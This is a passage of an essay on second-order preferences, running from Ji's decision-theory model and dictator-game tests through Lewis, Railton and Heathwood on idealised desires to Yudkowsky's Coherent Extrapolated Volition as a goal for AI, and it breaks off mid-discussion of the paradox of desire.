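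In a 2024 draft, Ji assumed that a person has no preferences over outcomes and cares only about the act of choosing. This made the theory simpler but harder to test, since real drinkers care what they drink. An April 2025 draft added preferences over outcomes as an extension, and *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) includes them in the main theory. In that version, a person values each choice both for its outcome and for what it reveals about their preferences, and the axioms identify the two values separately.

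The 2025 extension shows how this separation can work. It adds an outcome value f(x) to the earlier formula:

U(x, A) = f(x) + v(x) − v(r(A)).

If a menu has only one option, the last two terms cancel, so the person's ranking of single options reveals f. Any further differences on larger menus must then come from the second-order preference.

Suppose the drinker enjoys beer more than coffee, so that f is 1.5 for beer and 1 for coffee, while his ideal values are still 0 for beer and 1 for coffee. If someone else hands him a drink, he would rather get beer. But if he has to choose, he orders coffee. If his reference is the best option, coffee is worth 1 + 0 = 1 and beer is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If his reference is the worst option, coffee is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and beer is worth 1.5 + 0 = 1.5.

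His preferences over menus show which reference he uses. If he is prone to guilt, the menu with both drinks is worth 1 to him and a menu with only beer is worth 1.5, so he would like the coffee removed. If he is prone to pride, the menu with both is worth 2, so he would rather keep the choice. In this example, we can tell the two attitudes apart by observing which drink he would rather be handed, which he orders, and whether he wants the choice.

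### Giving up the best outcome

Ji also describes a more surprising pattern, in which a person removes the best outcome from the menu to make a better choice. His example is a dictator game, an experiment in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the division. The dictator can keep $5 and give $5, or keep $6 and give $4. He expects himself to be selfish but thinks he should care about the other player, so choosing the fair division would make him proud. If a third option gives each player $6.50, it is best for both, so choosing it requires no sacrifice and doesn't show whether he is fair.

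To represent this, Ji lets the reference depend on a second ranking, e, which describes what the judge expects the chooser to want. The value of the reference is

max [v(x) + e(x)] − max e(y).

In this example, e is the money the dictator keeps and v is the money he gives. When only the fair and selfish divisions are available, the reference is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and choosing the fair division is worth 5 − 4 = 1. Adding the third option raises the reference to 13 − 6.5 = 6.5, so choosing that option is worth 6.5 − 6.5 = 0.

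Suppose each dollar he keeps is also worth half a unit to him as an outcome. Choosing the fair division from the smaller menu gives him 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 units, but choosing the third option from the larger menu gives him only 3.25. So he would rather have the smaller menu, even though both players end up with $1.50 less. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, someone would remove an option he would otherwise choose only if it is a temptation that he ranks lower on reflection. The third option is not such a temptation, because it is better by both of the dictator's rankings.

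Ji proposes offering people this choice of menus as a test. If people removed the third option, this would be hard to explain without a preference about choosing. But a dictator who values pride in this way might still keep the larger menu, because removing the option would make him feel responsible for depriving both players of money. Failing to find the pattern would therefore be only weak evidence against the theory.

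Another of Ji's proposed tests avoids this problem by asking people to choose a dictator. A recipient who cares only about money sees how the candidates behaved in earlier games, and knows that his dictator will choose between the fair and selfish divisions. He should most want the candidate who chose the fair division over the selfish one, and least want the candidate who did the reverse. Candidates who had only one option, or who chose a division that was best for everyone, should rank in between, because he can't tell from their choices whether they favor fairness.

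This would test Ji's axioms without having to infer a person's feelings from the menus he chooses. However, the recipient wants a fair dictator only because a fair dictator will give him more money. The experiment could show that people rank other people's preferences consistently, but not that anyone wants his own preferences to be different, as the smoker does.

### Feelings that choices do not reveal

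The dictator's sense of responsibility is an example of a more general problem. Choosing can produce guilt, pride or anxiety, which affect how well off a person is, but we cannot tell from the person's choices what those feelings are. Ji calls this the non-comparability problem and credits it to *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024).

Suppose that having to choose from a certain menu makes a person anxious, and lowers his welfare by 10 units whatever he picks. He will still pick the same option as he would without the anxiety, because every option loses the same amount. Letting him choose between this menu and another may not reveal the loss either, because choosing a menu is also an act that he may feel proud or guilty about. Offering him a choice between sets of menus only moves the problem up a level, and Frankfurt's critics made a similar objection to third-order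 desires.

Bernheim and colleagues respond by describing what people consume in terms of the sensations it produces, and by combining data on choices with reports of well-being. As Ji explains the method, participants choose from menus that the experimenters assign, so they are not responsible for the menus. They also report the mental states, such as pride or guilt, that they associate with each option. The researchers use the choices to estimate how much people value each mental state, then calculate from these estimates how well off a person would be with a given choice from a given menu.

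Bernheim and colleagues applied their approach in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about consequential economic decisions. They found that methods based only on choices, even choices between menus, mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the options available. Asking people how happy or satisfied they are also misses other things that matter to their welfare.

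Reports of guilt and pride bring us closer to second-order preferences, but these feelings are not second-order preferences themselves. A dictator may feel guilty that the other player went home with less money without objecting to his own liking for money. A smoker may wish he did not want cigarettes without feeling guilty when he smokes one. An experimenter who wants to find out about a second-order preference has to ask about it directly.

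Even a complete record of someone's feelings would not be enough to decide how others should respond. Ji imagines a mother who knows that if she tells her son to clean his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. If she cared only about how he feels now, she would clean it herself and say nothing. But she may tell him anyway, because she thinks the guilt will help him become more responsible. An observer who did not know her aim could easily misread her decision as a sign that the boy enjoys defying her.

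### Asking people about their preferences

Psychologists have described first-order preferences as reflexive, meaning that people act on them without deliberating, and second-order preferences as reflective, meaning that they take people's values and beliefs into account. They suggest that first-order preferences depend on fast, intuitive thinking and second-order preferences on slow, deliberate thinking. On this account, self-control is acting on a second-order preference despite a conflicting first-order preference.

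On this account, reflexive preferences need not be crude. A workaholic may prefer to work all the time because he once decided that hard work was valuable, and the preference has since become a habit. People also need not always act on their second-order preferences. If satisfying a reflexive preference is worth more to someone than following his reflections, he should satisfy it. This is close to Bruckner's idea of weighing everything a person wants in a single ordering.

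The proposal synthesizes earlier research, reports no new experiments, and leaves questions about self-control and regret for later work. It does suggest that if second-order preferences depend on deliberation, people who are hurried or distracted should act on them less often. But that result would show only that deliberation matters, because people can deliberate without considering their own preferences, as Jimmy did over his cake, and a smoker may wince at his own craving without deliberating.

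A survey could ask the smoker directly whether he would rather smoke or abstain tonight, and then whether he would rather have a different preference. If he says he would, the interviewer could ask whether he would still want the new preference if smoking were banned and a drug spared him any frustration. His answer would help show whether he wants the new preference for its own sake.

### Using the answers in welfare economics

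The economist João Ferreira argues that answers of this kind could help economists judge what is good for people. In *Conflicted Individuals*, Ferreira (2017) reviews how economists might use preferences over preferences to explain and evaluate behaviour. Many behavioural economists assume that each person has a stable underlying preference, and treat choices inconsistent with it as mistakes. But *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* points out that a person may endorse some of these choices. For example, someone who used to prefer long working hours may prefer time at home after having a child, and be glad of the change. Her behaviour is inconsistent over time, but it would be odd to call it an error.

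Ferreira sketches two models of such judgements. In one, people look back at their choices and decide whether they identify with the preferences behind them. In the other, their preferences change over time, and they may or may not identify with the change. The distinction is useful for cases like the smoker's, because regretting a cigarette is different from objecting to a taste for cigarettes while it is still forming.

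Ferreira proposes using information about second-order preferences to refine a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed for ranking options when people choose inconsistently. Roughly, the method ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a man smokes in bars but abstains at home, it gives no ranking. If he endorses what he does at home and rejects what he does in bars, an economist could use that information to rank abstaining above smoking. If he endorses both, because he likes being someone who smokes only with friends, his choices may not need correcting.

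Asking people whether they endorse their preferences is meant to find disagreements that their choices don't show, such as one between two smokers who choose alike. A critic could call this extra information unnecessary, using the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition of a preference as a comparison that already takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On that definition, a smoker who wishes he preferred abstaining has either counted his wish already or not finished forming his preference. Ferreira objects that Hausman also requires preferences to come from rational deliberation, which excludes many of the intuitions and feelings that people act on. Hausman's definition may well be better for predicting choices in a game, but it hides the disagreement between the two smokers.

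### Sincere answers and approved ones

People know they are supposed to regret smoking, so some contented smokers will say they wish they didn't want to smoke. Asking them in private makes this less likely. A smoker's actions are better evidence than his words if he has no audience, as when he secretly pays for a treatment to remove his craving.

Survey researchers can also estimate how many people are hiding an unpopular view. They give one group of smokers three harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them, not which ones. A second group gets the same statements plus one more, such as "I am happy to want cigarettes." If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 1.7, then about 30 per cent of smokers are happy to want cigarettes. If only 10 per cent say so when an interviewer asks them directly, about 20 per cent are hiding their view. This method can correct the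 total, but it cannot identify which smokers were insincere.

Hiding the choice of menu does not rule out a concern for reputation if the later choice from that menu is public. In Ji's dictator game, the dictator chooses his menu in private but divides the money in public, and the other player does not know that the dictator had any influence over the menu. A dictator who only wants to look fair therefore has a reason to remove the third option, just as one who wants to be fair does, because removing it lets him make an impressive sacrifice in front of someone. An experimenter could tell the two motives apart by also hiding who divided the money. A dictator who then stopped removing the option would have been concerned with his reputation.

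Someone who went on removing it even in private might still want to think of himself as fair more than he wants to be fair, since he would know what he chose. We could ask whether he would take a pill that made him prefer fairness but left him with no memory of taking it and no pride in the result. If he would not, then he wanted to think well of himself.

A socially approved answer can also be sincere. A smoker who learned to dislike smoking from his family may secretly pay to lose his craving. But his wish to lose it, like Larry's wish, might not last if he were better informed.

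## What a better-informed self would want the actual self to want

An interviewer can ask a smoker what he wants to want, but not what he would want to want if he knew more. Anyone who makes a claim about what he would want to want has to specify the conditions he would have to meet, and whether the better-informed smoker's wish is about his own desires or those of the actual smoker.

Suppose a smoker wants an ordinary cigarette. He wishes he wanted a "light" one instead, because he wrongly believes that light cigarettes are much safer. If he fully understood what smoking does, he would want no nicotine at all. But he would also know that his actual self always relapses after a day without nicotine, so he would want that self to want nicotine gum.

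| | What he wants tonight | What he wants the actual smoker to want |
|---|---|---|
| The actual smoker | An ordinary cigarette | A light cigarette |
| The fully informed smoker | No nicotine | Nicotine gum |

Frankfurt's second-order desires belong in the top right cell of the table. The rows differ in who does the wanting, and the columns differ in what the wanting is about. Consulting a better-informed self and asking about desires therefore need separate justifications. For example, a reason to consult a better-informed version of a smoker isn't by itself a reason to ask what he would want the actual smoker to want, rather than whether he would want the actual smoker to smoke.

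### Lewis's definition of value

David Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted as Lewis, 1999) defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. On this theory, something is a value just when we would value it under ideal conditions, which means when we imagine it as fully and accurately as possible.

To find out whether abstinence is a value, the smoker should imagine living without cigarettes, including the mornings without a cough and the parties where he stays inside while his friends go out to smoke. If he would then want to want to abstain, abstinence counts as a value, even if he still wants to smoke. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that Lewis requires only the ability to imagine accurately, not knowledge of every fact. A smoker can believe all the statistics about lung disease without knowing what it is like to be short of breath.

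This definition allows people to value things they do not want. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith discusses Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave someone with no desire for a good he still recognises. A depressed man may not want to see his friends, but wish that he did. A deeper depression could take away that wish too, even if he still believed that friendship is good. By Lewis's definition, he would then no longer value friendship. Friendship could still be a value, however, because that depends on what he would want to want under ideal conditions.

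Lewis's definition stops at the second order, for good reason. If valuing is desiring to desire, a third-order desire is a desire to value something. A man who admires his ascetic friends may wish he valued abstinence while being content with his taste for cigarettes. It would be odd to say that he already values abstinence. If valuing required a third-order desire, we could not say that he wishes he valued something he does not.

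Sobel reports Smith's complaint that Humean theories of practical reason have no grounds for appealing to second-order desires rather than to whichever desire is stronger. This is close to Watson's objection that a higher-order desire is just one more competing desire. Smith's complaint is less of a problem for Lewis, who was defining an attitude, than for someone who uses his definition to decide whether the smoker should have his cigarette.

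Lewis also accepted that people's values might differ. Two people could imagine a solitary life equally well, but only one might want to want it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that the "we" in the definition depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. In the extreme case, someone who calls solitude a value speaks only for himself. Two people who seem to disagree about solitude may then both be right, a problem that Egan (2012) takes up in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. This problem matters less for helping one particular smoker than for building a theory of value for everyone.

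Lewis's theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if everyone's dispositions had been different, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort." For example, a tobacco company that could change what everyone would want to want might come close to making cigarettes valuable.

The ideal conditions are an important part of the theory. González de Prado's adaptation leaves them out, and defines right actions, from a person's current perspective, as those the person now desires to desire to perform. If Huckleberry Finn wishes he wanted to hand Jim over, this version makes handing Jim over right from Huck's perspective. Lewis could instead ask what Huck would want to want after vividly imagining life as a slave. The answer would probably be better, but that depends on Huck's psychology. A crueller boy might imagine that life accurately and still wish he wanted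 to hand Jim over.

### Railton's dehydrated traveller

Three years before Lewis, the American philosopher Peter Railton used a similar idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) to define what is good for a particular person. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. This turns A into A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's position. Whatever would satisfy those wants is good for A. Railton calls this non-moral goodness, because what is good for a person in this sense could still be morally bad.

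Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon help, even with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. If Lonnie-Plus took Lonnie's place, he would still want to want them, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton says that Tad's wants fit his interests better than Lonnie's do, and that this explains Tad's recovery even if he wanted the right drink by luck.

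On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him and also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Lonnie-Plus's wanting the fluids does not make them good. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where an observer who knew all the relevant physics might assign a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, but the laws of physics fix that chance, not the observer's opinion. The comparison is imperfect because we can describe the uranium's chance of decaying without mentioning observers. It is harder to explain what makes facts about water and digestion amount to a fact about Lonnie's good without saying that he would care about them once he understood them.

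### Advice and imitation

Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of a person A, would want for A rather than for himself, because idealisation changes a person's needs as well as his opinions. A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it. If A copied him, A would stop trying to learn, although he may badly need to know more. Similarly, a smoker who copied his informed self would go without nicotine tonight and relapse tomorrow, whereas his informed self would advise him to chew nicotine gum.

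Smith later made this point by adapting Watson's example of a furious squash player. A perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual player should not try this, because he might hit his opponent once he got close. A calm adviser who knew this would want him to leave the court.

Asking an adviser about desires causes a different problem, because having a desire can be good or bad for reasons other than the value of its object. An insomniac may lie awake because he wants so badly to sleep. An informed adviser would want him to stop wanting and seeking sleep, even though sleep would still be good for him. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, by contrast, the adviser would want you to want the toxin, because wanting it earns you a million dollars, even though drinking it would do you no good.

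Railton could avoid both results by asking A+ what he would want to happen to A. He comes close when he adds that Lonnie-Plus might merely want to act in a way that would satisfy a want for clear fluids. But then A's desires matter only as one part of his life among others. They would matter a good deal to the smoker who finds it degrading to crave cigarettes, and hardly at all to Lonnie, who would recover just as well on a drip.

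### Whether one person could compare every life

Lonnie-Plus needs to know about only two drinks, but an adviser on how to live would need to know what it is like to be a monk, a father or a sailor. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all questioned whether anyone could know this about every life open to him, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples was that someone who has had one possible first kiss can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, a man who remembers years of addiction could not know how life feels to someone who has never had a craving.

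If, as a defender might suppose, the adviser forgets each life before sampling the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the preferences he then forms. A person who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would be in a very strange state of mind.

Railton suggests building up to full information in small steps, since we often know how a limited change in belief would affect someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want his desire for milk to move him to act, and would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition against it. A long series of such changes might take us from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus, if their order makes no difference to the result. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and the first kiss suggests that order can matter. A man who learned about both monastic and family life might end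 up preferring whichever he learned about first.

In that case there may be no answer about which life is better for him. Railton is willing to accept that several sets of wants could be equally good for a person, and he doesn't consider this pluralism a problem. But being equally good is different from being impossible to compare. If the two lives were exactly equal, a slightly better library would make the monastery the better choice. If the man's preference depended on which life he learned about first, it might still do so after the library improved.

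This objection is weak when the choice is between milk and water, or cigarettes and gum, because one person can know enough about both options. In 2009, Sobel still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being, although he did not claim to have answered every objection to them, including his own.

### What full information does to the adviser

An adviser who could take in so much information might stop caring about the things the actual person cares about. According to Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, judging a person's life by his desires is appealing because the standard should not be completely alien to his own ends. If information gives the adviser different ends, his advice could be as alien to the person as a stranger's.

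Sobel replies that a good can suit a person before he wants it. Someone who has never tasted butter pecan ice cream may love it when he does, and visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that the answers threaten their identity. This is convincing for ice cream and restaurants, where the new information serves tastes people already have. But a man who had vividly imagined every possible life might have entirely new tastes. He might view returning to his old life as most of us view living with a serious brain injury.

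Railton tries to limit this effect by having A+ imagine himself in A's position. But if Lonnie-Plus took on everything about Lonnie, he would take on Lonnie's ignorance as well, and would ask for milk. He has to imagine having Lonnie's stomach and tastes while keeping his own knowledge, along with any effects that knowledge has had on him. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside. He compares this to a problem in ordinary research on preferences, where asking people what they prefer can change their answers. He says we need a "perturbation theory" to deal with such interference, but does not supply one.

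### Why informed desires should count for more

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct, and a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, Enoch argued, correcting a person's desires makes sense if they are a guide to some independent fact about what is good for him. But if his desires determine what is good for him, correcting them cannot make them more accurate. The theorist then seems to have chosen ideal conditions because they produce the answers he already wanted.

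Sobel answers that desires can be accurate about the options themselves. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the miserable one she would get. Information helps her form a desire about the real marriage, without assuming beforehand that she ought to avoid it. Similarly, ice cream tasters may clean their palates between flavours to taste each one properly. This improves the test without assuming that any flavour ought to win.

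He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so it would be a poor choice for someone who wanted to guarantee a particular answer. Enoch was not persuaded, and returned to the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply justifies only some of the kinds of idealisation that theorists have included. It gives a reason to provide the smoker with facts and experience, but not to make him calmer, kinder or more consistent, unless that helps him see his options accurately. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, for instance, includes improvements in character. Sobel's reply also doesn't explain why we should ask the informed smoker about his desires, so it supports moving down the table but not across it.

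### Purified preferences

Behavioural economists face a practical version of this problem, because people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant to their interests. Some treat the resulting inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They take the name "preference purification" from Hausman, who supports the approach.

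Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler offer one version. They argue for "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that steer people without removing any options. A cafeteria manager, for example, can put the fruit where customers will notice it. Sunstein and Thaler want nudges to make people better off by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A person with all of these would be much like A+.

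Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has the person's true preferences, and the shell prevents it from acting on them. Psychologists can say a lot about the mechanisms in the shell, such as hunger and limited attention. But the economists who take this approach offer no psychology of the inner agent. They assume it is rational and do not explain how it would arrive at one set of preferences rather than another.

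Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. A perfectly consistent student would presumably give the same valuation in both situations. But consistency doesn't determine what that valuation should be, and the students were not missing any information that could settle it.

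Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Hunger explains the difference, but that does not make the healthy snack the true preference, because a worker choosing after lunch might equally have underestimated how much she would enjoy a Mars bar.

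Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and confused customers fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume these customers would prefer to pay less. Lonnie is in a similar position, because he already wants to settle his stomach and is only wrong about how to do it. A smoker who knows the risks may be more like the students with the mugs. Better information could leave his conflict between pleasure and health unresolved, with no fact about which should take priority.

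When a person's choices depend on context, an actual second-order desire may help determine which choice to favor, without assuming an inner rational agent. If a worker wishes that hunger did not make her want chocolate, that wish is part of her ordinary psychology, and it gives an economist some reason to prefer the choice she makes after lunch. But second-order desires may depend on context too. Research on happiness has found that people judging their lives as a whole give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A smoker may wish to lose his craving more strongly during a coughing fit than at a party, and it is not obvious which wish is distorted.

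### Counting the desires people actually have

The philosopher Chris Heathwood avoids these difficulties by not idealising desires at all. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he defends a theory on which a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their actual desires, both first-order and second-order. He considers theories based on ideal desires untenable, but argues for that in other work. Here he mainly aims to show that actual desires can explain cases that have led other philosophers to restrict or idealise the desires that count.

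Part of the explanation is that people have many desires over a lifetime. A desire theorist can say that the best outcome for someone is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied desires over frustrated ones, not the one he most wants at the moment. The woman who marries her sweetheart satisfies one strong desire on her wedding day, but an unhappy marriage will frustrate many others later, so it is bad for her whatever she would have wanted with full information. Donald Hubin suggests another way to do without idealised desires, by counting only what people actually want for its own sake and using information to find the means. On his view, Lonnie should drink clear fluids because he wants to feel better.

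Counting every desire equally has implausible results, however. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another injection every morning. If you became addicted and had a free supply for life, you would satisfy 365 more desires a year, but nobody would think that the person who addicted you had done you a favour. Heathwood answers by distinguishing two senses of "desire". A person wants something in the behavioural sense if he is disposed to try to get it, and in the other sense only if it genuinely appeals to him. Heathwood counts only desires of the second kind, so injections that don't appeal to the addict don't benefit him.

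Heathwood applies the same distinction to a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. The smoker does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he has a terrible time. If he then dies of an aneurysm unrelated to smoking, he would have been better off smoking that month. An idealised theory can explain this, because a man who knew he was about to die might not have wanted to quit. Heathwood explains it differently. He says that cigarettes appealed to the smoker and going without them did not, so abstaining did not satisfy the kind of desire that counts towards well-being.

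On this theory, losing a craving is good in itself for a smoker who longs to be free of it for its own sake. A smoker who wants to lose it only because he fears cancer would gain only from the other desires he satisfied by living longer. Second-order desires thus count for no more than first-order desires of the same strength, much as in Bruckner's single ordering.

The willing addict is harder for Heathwood to deal with, especially if a tobacco company made him willing. He wants cigarettes and wants to want them. If they will make him ill, Heathwood can point to the desires that the illness will frustrate. If they are harmless, Heathwood's theory implies that the company has made his life better. A theory of idealised desires could avoid this conclusion, but only if the addict would want to be rid of his craving once he knew how he had acquired it, and he might still be glad that he smokes.

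## Extrapolated volition as a target for AI

Lewis and Railton defined what is good by appeal to people's better-informed selves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using such selves to choose a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes they would share, which he called their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The essay describes what he wanted such a system to do but leaves open how to build it.

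### Fred and the two boxes

In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. The two differ because Fred lacks a single fact, and he would choose box B himself if he could see inside the boxes.

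Here better information helps Fred get something he already wants, as it would have helped Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) suspects that theories of idealised desire are appealing partly because of easy cases like this.

It is harder to say how Fred would want someone to write the code of an AI. Yudkowsky now makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Chance events along the way would probably change the code he wrote. Yet some of his present wishes are already relevant. Even if he does not know what a paperclip is, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

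### What the clauses change

Yudkowsky summarises the proposal in a list of clauses, which he calls poetic. Some idealise the person, and others rely on his second-order preferences.

| Clause | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B | Idealisation |
| Thought faster | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana thinks for another week and finds a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear | Idealisation |
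| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred loses a hatred that he wishes he did not feel | Second-order preference |
| Had grown up farther together | People's views develop through contact with each other, not alone in padded cells | Idealisation |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | A desire counts only if Fred would want it to count | Second-order preference |

The idealising clauses apply to Fred whether he likes them or not, so the AI works out what he would want with more knowledge even if he would rather stay ignorant. The other two clauses depend on what Fred himself wishes. They help explain why an idealised smoker should be calmer or kinder as well as better informed, a question that Sobel's defence of full information left open. If the smoker wishes he were kinder, no theorist has imposed that improvement on him.

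The clause about growing up together is harder to classify because it depends on who chooses which social influences to include. Yudkowsky wants to include those that make people nicer, and suggests that people's volitions may exclude influences such as the appeal of trashy television. This clause also depends on Fred's second-order preferences if he makes the choice, but if the designers make it, they decide part of the result in advance.

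Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, lists three main directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity". Reflectivity means knowing oneself better and having somewhat more self-control. More self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, which is much the same question that Frankfurt and Watson disagreed about.

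### Fred's wish to murder Steve

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. If we could look into Fred's mind, we would find that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and this hope would deepen over the years even after he learned that no such beings exist. If his hatred faded, he would reject his plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

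Fred's predicted horror is not enough to support this conclusion, because if his hatred grew instead, he might be just as horrified that he had ever thought of sparing Steve. The reason to favour the less hateful Fred is the actual Fred's second-order desire to hate less. Yudkowsky first checks that this desire would survive if Fred stopped believing in celestial beings, so the AI relies on what Fred would want to want if he knew more.

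The order of these steps can matter. Huckleberry Finn, in the version where he wishes he could stop feeling sympathy for Jim, might lose that wish if he first learned more about slavery. But if the AI first made him more like the person he wishes he were, he would lose his sympathy, and learning about slavery might then not change his mind. Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred suggests putting knowledge first, but his list of clauses does not set an order.

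### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to describe how far an AI can rely on an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is the range of results an extrapolation might have. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, there is no spread, but if there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one, there is some. Wishing to be a better person can increase spread if you are unsure what kind of person to become. It can also reduce spread, for example if you are undecided between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if you were nicer.

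*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your volition is muddled when you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. Fred's volition is also muddled if he refuses to consider that box A might be empty but would be indignant to find it empty.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition, such as Fred's volition to choose box B. A medium-distance volition, such as Fred's volition not to kill Steve, would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to you.

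The greater these quantities are, the less an AI should act on an extrapolation, but they weaken instructions to do something faster than they weaken warnings against doing something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. This might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify preventing anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

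A mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken instruction. Out of 1,000 possible futures, an instruction to bring about one rules out the other 999, while a warning against one rules out only that one. This advantage depends on warnings being few and narrow, since 999 separate warnings would have the same effect as the instruction. Distant selves with a strong power to object could therefore determine much of what happens.

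While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the initial procedure should perhaps not contain these rules, because requiring compromise could make the procedure too hard to replace. He kept the principle that when spread and muddle are high, a young AI should leave the question pending, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

### Which desires should count

Under the last clause in the table, the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it works out what his volition favours. His hatred of Steve is an easy case because he wants to be rid of it. But his view about which desires should count comes from his desires, and the AI does not yet know which of those count.

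To see when this circle causes problems, say that one desire excludes another if it is partly a desire for the other not to count. Suppose a desire counts unless some desire that counts excludes it. If C is the set of desires the AI provisionally counts, let F(C) be the set of desires that no desire in C excludes. The AI has a stable answer when F(C) = C, meaning that C is a fixed point of F.

The procedure works for a smoker who has only a craving and a wish that the craving not count. If the AI starts by counting both, applying F once leaves only the wish, and applying it again changes nothing. The result is the same from any starting point.

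A man might long to be disciplined and also love being spontaneous. Each desire is partly a desire that the other have no influence.

| Desires the AI provisionally counts | Desires that count after applying F |
|---|---|
| Discipline only | Discipline only |
| Spontaneity only | Spontaneity only |
| Both | Neither |
| Neither | Both |

The two stable answers are to count only the desire for discipline or only the desire for spontaneity. An AI that starts by counting both will reach neither answer, because it will alternate forever between counting both desires and counting none. If it instead examines them one at a time, starting with discipline, it drops discipline because spontaneity still counts and excludes it. Nothing then excludes spontaneity, so spontaneity stays. If it starts with spontaneity, only discipline stays. The man's desires do not determine which order the AI should use.

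A single desire can leave the AI with no stable answer about which desires to count. A man who is tired of examining himself might want none of his desires about his own desires to count. This is itself a desire about his desires, so if it counts, it excludes itself and doesn't count. If it doesn't count, nothing excludes it, so it counts.

### The paradox of desire

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for theories, like Heathwood's, on which people are better off when they get what they want. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) considers a simple theory of this kind, on which a person's welfare at a given moment is the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones.

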